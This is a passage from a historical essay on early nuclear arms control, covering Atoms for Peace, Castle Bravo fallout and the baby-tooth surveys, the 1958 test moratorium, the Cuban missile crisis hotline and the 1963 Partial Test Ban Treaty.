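Critics charged that Atoms for Peace helped countries toward the weapons it was supposed to prevent. The British writer Leonard Beaton, whom Fischer quotes, wrote in 1966 that only a social psychologist could hope to explain why the nuclear powers had spread the industry needed to make bombs in the belief that this would make the world safer. American officials had seen the problem by 1956, when John Hall of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission asked whether the United States should abandon the policy. He answered no, because other suppliers would take its place and care less about how their customers used the technology.

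The critics' best example was India, which exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974 using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States its heavy water. India had promised both countries that it would use them peacefully, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. When CIRUS started up in 1960, the agency still had no general safeguards rules. The reactor's heat output of 40 megawatts was small enough for the rules adopted in January 1961, but they applied only to plants that the agency had helped or that governments had chosen to place under them.

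India had capable physicists and its own uranium, so it might well have built a bomb without foreign help, but it would probably have taken longer. The foreign help it received came through direct deals, so the case counts against the wider policy of exporting reactors before an inspection system existed, and much less against the agency itself. Hall's argument about other suppliers also has support, since France agreed after the Suez crisis of 1956 to provide Israel with the Dimona reactor and reprocessing technology outside any Atoms for Peace arrangement.

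Defenders of the policy reply that promotion made inspection possible. In *Roundtable Review 15-24* (Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues, 2024), a set of reviews of Roehrlich's book, the historian Melina Antonia Buns relates Roehrlich's argument that technical aid was the agency's "selling point" and drew in a broad membership that safeguards could then reach. Davenport likewise describes access to technology as a necessary trade-off for control over its use. Fischer adds that nuclear knowledge was going to spread anyway and that at first only the United States showed any interest in leading the effort to control it. He is not neutral, since he helped negotiate the statute and then worked for the agency until 1981, but the agency's history supports much of what he says. Countries that called inspection colonialism still joined, and by 1965 there were inspectors and tested procedures for the Non-Proliferation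 Treaty to build on. But the reply does not justify the order of events. The United States signed its first reactor agreement under the new policy in May 1955, seven years before the agency inspected anything.

### Whether a crisis prompted it

No single emergency produced the IAEA. The closest candidate is the Soviet test of August 1953, which came less than four months before Eisenhower's speech and a little over three years before the statute. But the Oppenheimer panel had begun work in 1952, and other reasons for creating the agency had nothing to do with fear. American companies did not want to lose reactor sales to Britain and Canada, and Stalin's death in March 1953 had made negotiation look more promising. Two serious crises broke out in the fall of 1956, when Israel, Britain and France invaded Egypt and Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising. Both came too late to influence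 the statute, which the conference had approved on 23 October. They mostly harmed the new agency, because they ended the relatively calm period in which the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on it.

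## 1954–1961: fallout and the first halt to nuclear testing

The test moratorium of 1958 was the first restraint to change what the nuclear powers did with their weapons, and much of the pressure for it came from an American test that went wrong. On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it administered for the United Nations. The bomb's designers had expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15. Radioactive debris, or fallout, came down on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat.

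### The Bravo test and the people downwind

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the usual explanation for the error false. According to that explanation, the designers overlooked a source of tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily, in the bomb's lithium fuel. Neutrons make tritium from one isotope, lithium-6, but fast neutrons also make it from the more common isotope, lithium-7. The designers did know little about the lithium-7 reaction. But when Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, recalculated the test with modern computer codes, it found that lithium-7 had added little to the yield, and a second weapons laboratory got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers wrongly modeled materials under extreme pressure, but think the real cause may never be fully understood.

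The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024) estimates that the Castle Bravo explosion vaporized some ten million tons of coral, sand and water. Radioactive atoms came down with that debris. American officials blamed the fallout on a shift in the wind, but the Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) cites a later government study that attributes it to the way the explosion threw out debris like a volcano. Either way, the planners had left people living on Rongelap, about 110 miles away.

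*Radiation Doses and Cancer Risks in the Marshall Islands* (Simon, Bouville and colleagues, 2010) reconstructs the doses those people received. Natural sources outside the body give a person about a thousandth of a gray of radiation per year. The 64 people on Rongelap Island stayed for 51 hours before the Americans evacuated them. Adults there received about 1.6 grays from fallout on the ground, and about 7.6 grays to the thyroid gland from contaminated food and water. Young children's thyroid doses were about three times higher. For the Marshall Islands as a whole, the paper projects about 170 cancers from all the American tests, on top of about 10,600 that would have occurred anyway.

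The *Lucky Dragon*, a tuna boat with a crew of 23, was fishing 14 miles outside the danger area that the U.S. Navy had announced. The Navy had drawn that area to keep foreign observers away, and nobody had warned the crew of a test. They received between 1.7 and 6 grays of radiation during the two-week voyage home. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. Washington paid Japan $2 million in January 1955 for losses from Bravo and other tests.

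### From the stratosphere to milk and bone

Large particles of fallout land within hours or days, mostly near the test site. A big hydrogen bomb also lifts fine particles into the stratosphere, ten kilometers or more up, where they can stay for years before coming down around the world. By then the short-lived radioactive elements have mostly decayed, but most of the strontium-90 remains, because it takes nearly thirty years to lose half its radioactivity.

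Strontium also behaves chemically like calcium. *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet from the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other St. Louis residents, described how strontium-90 reaches people. Rain and snow carry it to the soil, plants absorb it, cows eat the plants, and people drink the milk. The body then builds it into bones and teeth. In bone it lies close to the marrow, where blood cells form, so scientists worried about leukemia as well as bone cancer.

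The committee began collecting baby teeth in December 1958. The crown of a tooth hardly changes after it forms, so the strontium in it reflects how much was in the child's diet when it formed. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, women volunteers organized "Tooth Roundups" in schools and cataloged tens of thousands of teeth a year. A laboratory to analyze the teeth, funded by the federal Public Health Service, opened in 1961.

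In *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, the biochemist Harold Rosenthal reported strontium-90 levels in the baby teeth of St. Louis children, measured in picocuries (a small unit of radioactivity) per gram of calcium. Teeth from children born in 1952–1954 averaged about 0.45. Incisors from children born in 1956 averaged 2.19, and those from children born in 1958 averaged 3.46. Levels peaked at 10.6 for births in late 1963 and early 1964.

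Rosenthal also found that the level in a tooth was a fixed fraction of the level in local milk, about 0.63 for incisors. Tooth growth explains this fraction. About 32 percent of an incisor's crown forms before birth. Relative to calcium, a pregnant woman's whole diet contained about 1.6 times as much strontium-90 as milk did, and about 18 percent of that level reached the fetus. The other 68 percent forms after birth, when a bottle-fed baby takes up strontium at about 80 percent of the level in milk. The expected fraction is therefore 0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18 + 0.68 × 0.8, or about 0.64. This match is a little weaker as evidence than it looks, because Rosenthal chose the 80 percent figure as a compromise between other estimates. But the proportional relationship held across years of rising fallout, which made it hard to deny that bomb tests were putting strontium into children.

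The survey's best-known finding came too late to affect the test ban. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports it as a fiftyfold rise between children born in 1950 and those born in 1963. Children start losing baby teeth at about six, so nobody could have measured the 1963 group until the end of the decade. The results that the physician Eric Reiss presented to the Senate in 1963 came from the teeth of children born several years earlier. Those teeth already showed a steep rise, though they were evidence of exposure, not illness.

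### How harm became pressure

Japan reacted first. In *Political Fallout*, the historian Toshihiro Higuchi describes how the authorities tried to reassure consumers by checking tuna against the strictest radiation standards available. But the inspectors found more contaminated fish, which caused a nationwide panic. Housewives led much of the protest that followed. Women in the Suginami district of Tokyo helped to start a petition against nuclear weapons, which grew into a national campaign with more than 30 million signatures by August 1955.

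Secrecy made the American position worse. Officials refused to tell Japanese doctors what was in the ash that had fallen on the crew. Japan had no atomic secrecy law, so its scientists analyzed the ash themselves and the results reached the press. At the end of March 1954, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss gave a press conference to calm the public, but alarmed them instead by saying that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city.

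On 2 April 1954 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing, without waiting for a treaty on disarmament. The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea within the month. They believed the United States was ahead in weapons technology and that the Soviet Union could use a halt to catch up, then break the agreement. The Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations that April, asking that the United States stop testing in their islands or at least take every precaution and pay for losses. American officials called the requests "eminently reasonable" but continued testing, and said there was no medical reason to expect lasting effects.

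Scientists organized more slowly. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto signed by Albert Einstein, who had died in April, and nine other scientists. It cited the *Lucky Dragon* as a warning of what fallout from a war could do, but it mainly urged governments to give up war. In May 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling launched a petition in St. Louis for a much narrower goal, an international agreement to stop testing. He gave it to the United Nations the following January, signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

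### The argument over small doses

Nobody disputed that the Rongelap doses were dangerous, but AEC officials and their critics disagreed about the far smaller doses that everyone else was getting. The officials compared these doses with natural radiation and said the risk to any one person was negligible. Pauling and many geneticists replied that there might be no safe dose. If harm is proportional to dose even at very low doses, a tiny risk multiplied by the world's population still means thousands of deaths and birth defects.

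An American and a British expert committee both reported on fallout in June 1956. Higuchi writes that both were reassuring about genetic damage but disagreed strongly about the cancer risk from strontium-90. Their disagreement allowed campaigners to argue for stopping the tests as a precaution. The United States and Britain had also backed a United Nations scientific committee, partly to keep the study of fallout separate from the question of a test ban. Japanese and Soviet scientists on that committee challenged the reassuring conclusion the two governments wanted.

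Later estimates partly support both sides. In a 2006 article in *American Scientist*, Simon, Bouville and Charles Land of the U.S. National Cancer Institute estimate that external radiation from fallout might eventually cause about 22,000 cancers in the United States, half of them fatal. About 60 million cancers would occur in the same population anyway, so the officials were right that each person's added risk was small, but the total was not small, as Pauling had argued. Much of the public argument, however, was about the wrong element. The article attributes about 49,000 thyroid cancers, with an uncertainty range of 11,300 to 212,000, to iodine-131 from the Nevada tests. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity in eight days and reached people mainly through fresh milk. Thyroid cancer is rarely fatal, but the estimated number of these cases is more than twice that for external radiation.

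Fallout was unusually easy to learn from because it did harm in peacetime and people could measure it. Nuclear war was a much greater danger, but estimates of it rested on guesses about what governments might do in a crisis, which citizens could not check. A dentist or a university chemist could test teeth or milk for fallout. Higuchi describes residents of Minnesota, Wales and other places testing local food in the late 1950s and finding badly contaminated wheat and milk, which forced officials to admit that they had little scientific basis for their assurances.

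The Marshall Islanders received the highest doses and had the strongest case, but they had almost no influence over American policy. The pressure came instead from people who could vote, such as parents in St. Louis. Even their votes had a limited effect at first. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests and lost heavily to Eisenhower. People also learned far more from fallout about testing than about the arms race. Underground tests would solve the pollution problem while leaving both powers free to improve their bombs, and Higuchi writes that American opponents of arms control developed the technique for that reason.

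### The Conference of Experts

A test ban would work only if each side could tell whether the other was cheating. Eight countries sent scientists to Geneva on 1 July 1958 to study the problem. In practice, the meeting was a negotiation between the Soviet Union and the West. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article for the CIA, describes a single Western team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada facing delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania.

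They agreed on a design in seven weeks. The N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* describes a network of 170 to 180 control posts around the world. The posts would record pressure waves in the air, radio signals and ground tremors, and would collect radioactive debris. Debris was the best proof of a nuclear explosion in the open air, because earthquakes and chemical explosions do not produce it.

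Underground explosions were harder to identify because they look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The experts relied mainly on the direction of the ground's first movement, since an explosion pushes outward on every side, whereas an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. But this direction is hard to read when the signal is weak. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes the experts' estimate that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton underground explosion. Each would require an on-site inspection, in which a team enters another state's territory and searches 40 to 80 square miles. The Soviet government associated such inspections with spying.

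Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, welcomed the finding that a ban could be supervised, especially because Soviet experts shared it. The finding on underground tests was soon revised, because it depended on data from one small American explosion in Nevada, code-named Rainier. More underground tests followed in October 1958, and the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records an American adviser telling colleagues that the new measurements were considerably more reliable. They also showed that underground explosions were harder to identify than the experts had thought, as the White House announced on 5 January 1959. Soviet negotiators, who had already accepted the experts' report, suspected the Americans of looking for a way out. The Americans had good technical reasons for the revision,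 but it damaged the negotiations because a ban would now either require more inspections or allow more undetected tests.

### The moratorium and its end

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if others did. It had just finished a large test series, and the United States and Britain had already scheduled theirs, so Moscow gave up little by making the offer and put its rivals in an awkward position. A 1958 working group, whose report the U.S. State Department later published, advised against stopping before the end of the American series, Hardtack. Unlike the Joint Chiefs in 1954, Eisenhower's science advisers argued that a halt after Hardtack would preserve the American lead for several years.

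After the experts reported, the United States and Britain offered to suspend tests for a year from 31 October. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Test Ban Talks* (1958), the offer required the Soviet Union to stop testing too and to join negotiations on the detection network. The Soviet Union resumed testing in the meantime, but all three countries had stopped by early November.

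The halt came four years and eight months after Bravo. That interval is the response lag, the time from the event said to have prompted an institution to the agreement that created it, although here the parties never signed an agreement. Fallout helps to explain why governments wanted to be seen stopping, and Higuchi credits it with influencing the decisions that led to the halt. It explains the date less well, because each side stopped after completing a major test series, and American advisers had come to see a military advantage in stopping.

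The halt lasted because each government expected political damage if it resumed testing, and because talks on a permanent treaty continued. The talks stalled over inspections and who would run the control posts. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had not promised to stop testing, tested in February 1960. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit, which might have helped the talks, collapsed.

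The Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so two days later. Premier Nikita Khrushchev blamed the French tests and the crisis over Berlin, where East Germany had begun building the Wall that month. The Soviet military also wanted to test new designs. Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists of the decision in July, while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva, and had overruled an objection from the physicist Andrei Sakharov. The informal halt could not prevent this because it required no notice of withdrawal and gave nobody the right to inspect test sites.

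The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests in the last four months of 1961 and 79 in 1962, almost all in the atmosphere. On 30 October 1961 it exploded the largest bomb ever tested, at 50 megatons. The bomb burst high enough that its fireball did not touch the ground, so it produced much less fallout than Bravo. The United States resumed testing underground in September 1961 and in the atmosphere the following April, and carried out 96 tests in 1962.

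In 1961 and 1962, countries conducted about 177 atmospheric tests with a combined yield of about 257 megatons. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) counts 543 atmospheric tests in all, and the *American Scientist* article puts the yield of all such tests at 440 megatons. Nearly three-fifths of the total yield therefore came in those two years, after the public had learned about strontium-90 and after the powers had shown that they could stop testing. In St. Louis, strontium-90 in milk peaked in June 1963, less than two months before the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed.

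## 1962–1963: the Cuban missile crisis, the hotline and the Partial Test Ban Treaty

American and Soviet nuclear testing was near its peak when the two countries came closest to war. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced on 22 October that the U.S. Navy would stop ships carrying weapons to the island, and six days later Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to remove American missiles from Turkey. By the following August the two governments had agreed on the hotline and, with Britain, on the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

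The ideas for the hotline and a limited test ban both predate the crisis. American officials had heard proposals for a direct link in 1958, and the United States had first offered to ban only atmospheric tests in 1959. Both agreements followed the crisis, so it is natural to credit the crisis with them. The former American negotiator Gottemoeller, in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, calls Cuba the first impetus toward true nuclear arms control.

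### How messages traveled during the crisis

Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged letters mainly through their embassies. *Embassy Moscow* (Mullins, 2013) describes the American embassy as little more than a relay station. Washington told it nothing for the first six of the crisis's thirteen days. Its staff then received, translated, encoded and dispatched about a dozen major messages in a week. The historian James Hershberg says in Marketplace's *Answer the red phone!* (2013) that messages also went by Western Union, the commercial telegraph company. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later wrote that a messenger on a bicycle came to collect his telegrams.

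Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, the first to suggest a way out of the crisis, took eleven and a half hours to get from the American embassy in Moscow to the White House. He offered to stop shipping arms to Cuba if Kennedy promised not to invade, and added that Soviet military specialists would then have no reason to stay. A messenger brought the letter to the embassy at 4:43 p.m. Moscow time, which was 9:43 a.m. in Washington. The embassy translated it and cabled it in sections, which reached the State Department between 6 p.m. and 9 p.m. Washington time. *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962) reproduces the telegram's heading, which gives 9:15 p.m. as the time the department passed it to the White House.

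Aleksandr Feklisov, a Soviet intelligence officer, had lunch that day with the American television reporter John Scali. By Scali's account, Feklisov suggested that the Soviet Union might dismantle its bases under United Nations supervision in return for a promise not to invade. Because of the delay, Scali's report reached American officials before the full letter did, and they read the two together as a single offer from the Kremlin. Fursenko and Naftali, in *The Scali-Feklisov Channel in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, write that this view was generally accepted until Feklisov disputed it at a conference in Moscow in 1989. The embassy had received the letter that morning, Washington time, so the lunch cannot have prompted it.

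Khrushchev wrote again on 27 October, now asking the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey as well. He feared an American invasion of Cuba. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, the Soviet leadership had the letter read on the radio at 5 p.m. Moscow time to avoid waiting for translators and telegraph operators. Kennedy was reading news agency reports of it within about half an hour, but so could everyone else, including Turkey and the other NATO members, which made it harder for him to accept the trade openly. He also had two letters with different terms and had not yet answered the first.

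Khrushchev used the radio again on 28 October to announce that he would withdraw the missiles. Kennedy answered that afternoon, before the official text had reached him (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*).

Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, conveyed the compromise over Turkey to Dobrynin in person on the evening of 27 October, rather than in either of these ways. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* reports that Robert Kennedy also gave him the number of a direct telephone line to the White House. This line was a makeshift version of the hotline that opened ten months later.

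Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, argues that poor communication made escalation more likely and the crisis harder to manage safely. This is persuasive for the last weekend, when a Soviet missile shot down an American plane over Cuba and some of Kennedy's advisers were pressing for air strikes, but less so for the first week. Mullins describes a plan by the diplomat Charles Bohlen to write privately to Khrushchev before taking any military step. A faster line would not have saved this plan, because Kennedy's advisers dropped it when they could not write a letter that would keep Khrushchev from turning it to his advantage.

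### The hotline

The economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin proposed a direct link to the American government in 1958. According to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017), Gorkin put the idea to both Khrushchev and Kennedy in 1960, and both expressed interest. Secretary of State Dean Rusk advised Kennedy to propose a telephone connection at the Vienna summit of June 1961, but nobody raised it there.

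At the Geneva disarmament conference in April 1962, the United States formally proposed rapid communications between heads of government, and a few months later the Soviet Union proposed much the same. But both had put the idea into draft treaties for general and complete disarmament, which neither expected to conclude soon, and the Soviet Union would not separate it from the rest of its program.

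On 12 December 1962, about six weeks after the crisis, the United States proposed several measures against accidental war, including a communications link, and said that governments could adopt them together or one at a time. The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963. Miller writes that this surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the missile crisis. The two governments signed the agreement on 20 June and opened the link on 30 August.

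The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) and its annex specified the equipment. A telegraph cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow and could carry messages in both directions at once. A radio circuit through Tangier let the operators coordinate their work and served as a backup. Each leader wrote in his own language and the receiving side translated, so the Soviet Union sent four Russian-language teleprinters to Washington and the United States sent four English-language ones to Moscow.

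Operators encrypted each message with a tape of random characters. Each government made the tapes for its own messages and gave copies to the other's embassy, so both could read the traffic without either learning anything about the other's secret codes. The Soviet Union paid for the line from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paid for the line from Washington to London, and the two split the cost of the stretch in between.

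The hotline carried text rather than voice, despite the popular legend of a red telephone, and its American terminal was in the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that the two governments chose text so that leaders would not depend on hurried translation. Simon and Simon add that a telephone call risked emotional outbursts and badly phrased remarks. Written messages arrived in minutes instead of hours and still gave the reader time to think.

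The hotline was easy to agree on mainly because it did not limit any weapon. It was also cheap, and it needed no inspectors, since each side would know at once if the line went dead. It took effect on signature, so Kennedy did not need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Diplomats call this kind of arrangement a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without restricting arms. On the day it was signed, Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step forward" and hoped that more encompassing agreements would follow.

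### The hotline in the 1967 war

The leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Simon and Simon count 19 messages between President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, from 5 to 10 June, plus one retransmitted telegram between their foreign ministers. The Soviets began every exchange but one. Their messages averaged 99 words and the American ones 167.

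In the exception, the link worked as its designers intended. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked and badly damaged an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the U.S. Navy sent aircraft toward it, which Soviet commanders might have taken as a sign that the United States was entering the war. Johnson told Kosygin that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020) reports that Johnson's message made a strong impression in Moscow.

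Two days later, with Israeli forces advancing in Syria, Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action and warn of a "grave catastrophe." In response, Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The fighting stopped that day, at least partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights. Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at that moment. This overstates the hotline's role, since Kosygin could have sent the same threat through his ambassador, although that would have taken longer and given Johnson more time to consider it.

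Neither leader used the line in the three weeks before the war either, while Egypt expelled United Nations troops and closed Israel's sea route to the south. A link between leaders can't help prevent a war if neither wants to talk. Another weakness, Simon and Simon note, is that a message can arrive before the embassies and intelligence agencies have found out what is happening. Johnson told Kosygin more than once that Israel was stopping when it wasn't, and the Soviet leaders suspected he was deceiving them.

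By the late 1960s ordinary diplomatic communications were as fast as the hotline, but leaders kept using the hotline anyway. Simon and Simon (2020) attribute this to its symbolism. In their view, a leader who uses the line signals that the situation is a crisis and that he is willing, for the moment, to treat the other leader as trustworthy. Their main evidence from 1967 is a change in Kosygin's tone, from accusations in a letter of 27 May to cooperation on 5 June. But Israel had attacked his allies in between and was winning, which gave him good reason to want a cease-fire whatever channel he used. Egilsson's *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* (2006) argues instead that governments came to value hotlines more for prestige than for usefulness in a crisis. Britain had tried to become a third party to the original hotline.

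There is therefore little evidence that the hotline changed what governments did. The *Liberty* message is the clearest case from 1967, but nobody can show that the Soviet Union would have misread the American aircraft without that message. Still, the link cost almost nothing, so preventing even a few misunderstandings would have made it worthwhile.

### The dispute over inspections

A test ban was harder to agree on, because the talks that began in 1958 had stalled over on-site inspections of tremors that might be earthquakes or underground tests. In 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a compromise in which each side could make a fixed number of inspections a year that the other could not refuse. Khrushchev liked the idea, and the argument turned to how many inspections to allow.

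| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | About 20 a year | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20, depending on the number of unexplained tremors | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | 7 | None |

The Western number fell partly for scientific reasons. In 1962, American seismologists found that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than they had thought, and that they could detect tremors from farther away. The Soviet number fell to zero after the moratorium collapsed and rose again after the Cuban missile crisis.

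Khrushchev believed that three inspections would be enough for Washington. He wrote to Kennedy on 19 December 1962 that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet official two to four would do. Dean denied it, and Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned eight to ten. The following spring, Khrushchev complained to Norman Cousins, an American editor who carried messages between the two leaders. He said he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections and then looked foolish when Washington asked for more.

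By a rough calculation, seven inspections a year at randomly chosen sites would have been roughly twice as likely as three to reach the site of a secret test. Suppose seismographs picked up 50 unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union in a year, one of which was a secret test. Three inspections would have a 6 percent chance of reaching the right place, and seven would have a 14 percent chance. If five of the 50 were secret tests, the chance of reaching at least one would be about 28 percent with three inspections and 55 percent with seven. Real inspectors would have improved these odds by choosing the most suspicious sites, but they might have searched the right area and missed the buried evidence.

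Neither number of inspections would have done much to stop a single small test, but seven could have deterred a series of tests, which weapons designers usually need. A compromise at five would probably have moved the dispute to other questions. The governments also disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search and how they would choose the sites. The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a complete ban, and Kennedy doubted that the Senate would approve one even with seven inspections. The Soviet military had its own reasons to keep foreigners away, since American estimates of its missile strength depended on what satellites could see.

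### The Moscow talks and the treaty

A partial ban avoided the problem of inspection, because countries can detect explosions in the open air without inspectors. Eisenhower had offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959. Kennedy and Macmillan offered one again in September 1961, just after the Soviet Union resumed testing, and in August 1962 they proposed a draft treaty covering the atmosphere, space and the oceans. Khrushchev rejected all three proposals, objecting that they would leave the United States free to test underground.

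In the spring of 1963 Kennedy and Macmillan proposed sending senior negotiators to Moscow, and Khrushchev agreed in early June. Kennedy announced the talks on 10 June in a speech at American University in Washington. He asked Americans to reconsider their attitude toward the Soviet Union and said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He also said a direct line between the capitals could help prevent dangerous delays and misreadings. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Khrushchev had already agreed to the talks, but the speech set a friendlier tone and offered the pledge on atmospheric testing as a concession before they began.

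On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. The talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, with Averell Harriman for the United States, Lord Hailsham for Britain and Andrei Gromyko, by then foreign minister, for the Soviet Union. Harriman asked about a complete ban, but Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer of three inspections, and the negotiators turned to the Western draft of the previous August.

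The negotiators finished the treaty in ten days. The Americans wanted an exception for peaceful explosions, such as blasting canals, but gave it up in return for a clause allowing countries to withdraw. Khrushchev wanted a nonaggression pact between NATO and the Soviet bloc at the same time, but settled for a promise to discuss it. The Western powers did not recognize East Germany and feared that its signature would imply that they did, so the negotiators let countries sign in Washington, London or Moscow. Each of the three governments could then ignore signatures it did not want to accept.

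The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, as well as underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It has no end date, and a party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. The notice requirement was an improvement on the moratorium, which the Soviet Union had ended with two days' warning.

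The treaty created no inspectorate and contained no provisions for verification. Each government relied on its own aircraft, seismographs and satellites, an approach known in later agreements as national technical means. The United States launched its first pair of satellites designed to detect nuclear explosions in October 1963, a week after the treaty took effect.

The three foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August, and Kennedy then had to persuade the Senate. The Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty on conditions that included an active program of underground tests and readiness to resume atmospheric ones. According to Cameron, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told senators that the treaty could even increase the American nuclear lead, because the United States was better at testing underground. The physicist Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, argued against the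 treaty. The Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the required two-thirds, and it entered into force on 10 October.

### Less fallout, more tests

By 1967, strontium-90 fallout over the Northern Hemisphere had dropped to less than a tenth of its 1963 rate. The United Nations scientific committee on radiation later estimated that the average person's dose from fallout peaked in 1963, at about 5 percent of the dose from natural sources, and eventually fell to about a twentieth of that peak.

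The treaty was only partly responsible for the initial drop. The last large American and Soviet atmospheric tests took place in late 1962, and much of the debris they left in the stratosphere would have come down within a few years anyway. The treaty kept the two powers from adding more, as they had done after the moratorium. France and China, which had not signed, carried out more than 60 atmospheric tests between them after it took effect, but these were far too few to replace the American and Soviet tests.

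The United States and the Soviet Union carried out about twice as many nuclear tests after the ban as before it. By the usual counts, the United States had carried out 347 tests by the end of 1963 and the Soviet Union 221. From 1964 until they stopped in the early 1990s, they carried out another 683 and 494, all underground. The United States averaged about 45 tests a year from 1964 to 1970, more than in any year before 1962 except 1958.

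Some of these explosions leaked. In January 1965 the Soviet Union set one off in Kazakhstan to create a reservoir, and debris reached Japan. An American test in Nevada in December 1970, code-named Baneberry, released a radioactive cloud through a crack in the ground. Countries complained about such cases, but none withdrew from the treaty.

The treaty made it hard to test the very largest bombs, since a multi-megaton explosion is difficult to contain underground. It also made it somewhat harder for a new country to develop a first bomb, which mattered to Moscow in the case of West Germany. But India, which signed the treaty in 1963, did not break it by setting off its 1974 explosion underground. The superpowers moved their testing underground too, and the ban did little to slow their weapons development. Parents who had campaigned against fallout got most of what they wanted, and much of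 the public pressure for a complete ban disappeared.

### What Cuba added

The evidence that the crisis led to an agreement is strongest for the hotline. Before October 1962, both governments had supported a link on paper but had left it inside disarmament plans that were making no progress. After the crisis, the United States offered it separately and the Soviet Union accepted. During the crisis, both leaders had seen the problem the link addressed, and no other event of those months explains the change nearly as well. The agreement came just under eight months after Khrushchev's broadcast of 28 October.

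The test ban followed the crisis by just over nine months, but the connection is looser. The two leaders turned to the subject immediately. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their exchange of 28 October, Khrushchev asked to continue discussing a ban on nuclear weapons, and Kennedy replied that a test ban should have priority. But in the next few months of bargaining, the Soviet Union only returned to its 1960 offer of three inspections, and then the talks stalled again.

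Both powers also had other motives. They had just finished their largest test series, as they had before the 1958 halt, so they had less to lose by stopping than in 1961. Fallout had made atmospheric testing unpopular. The Soviet quarrel with China was becoming an open break, and a Chinese delegation was in Moscow for failing talks with Khrushchev in the same month that Harriman was there. A treaty that China was certain to reject would isolate China, and Kennedy hoped the treaty might also hinder Chinese work on a bomb.

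Cameron gives Germany more weight than any of these. He argues that the failure in Cuba persuaded Khrushchev that a policy of confrontation could achieve nothing more, and that only then could the two powers reach the understanding over West Germany and Berlin that, in his view, underlay the treaty. On this account, the crisis helped cause the test ban by changing Soviet policy toward Europe, not simply by frightening both leaders. This fits the dates well, but it does not explain why Khrushchev waited until July to accept a treaty he could have had in December. The quarrel with China and his hopes for an agreement on three inspections may account for the delay.

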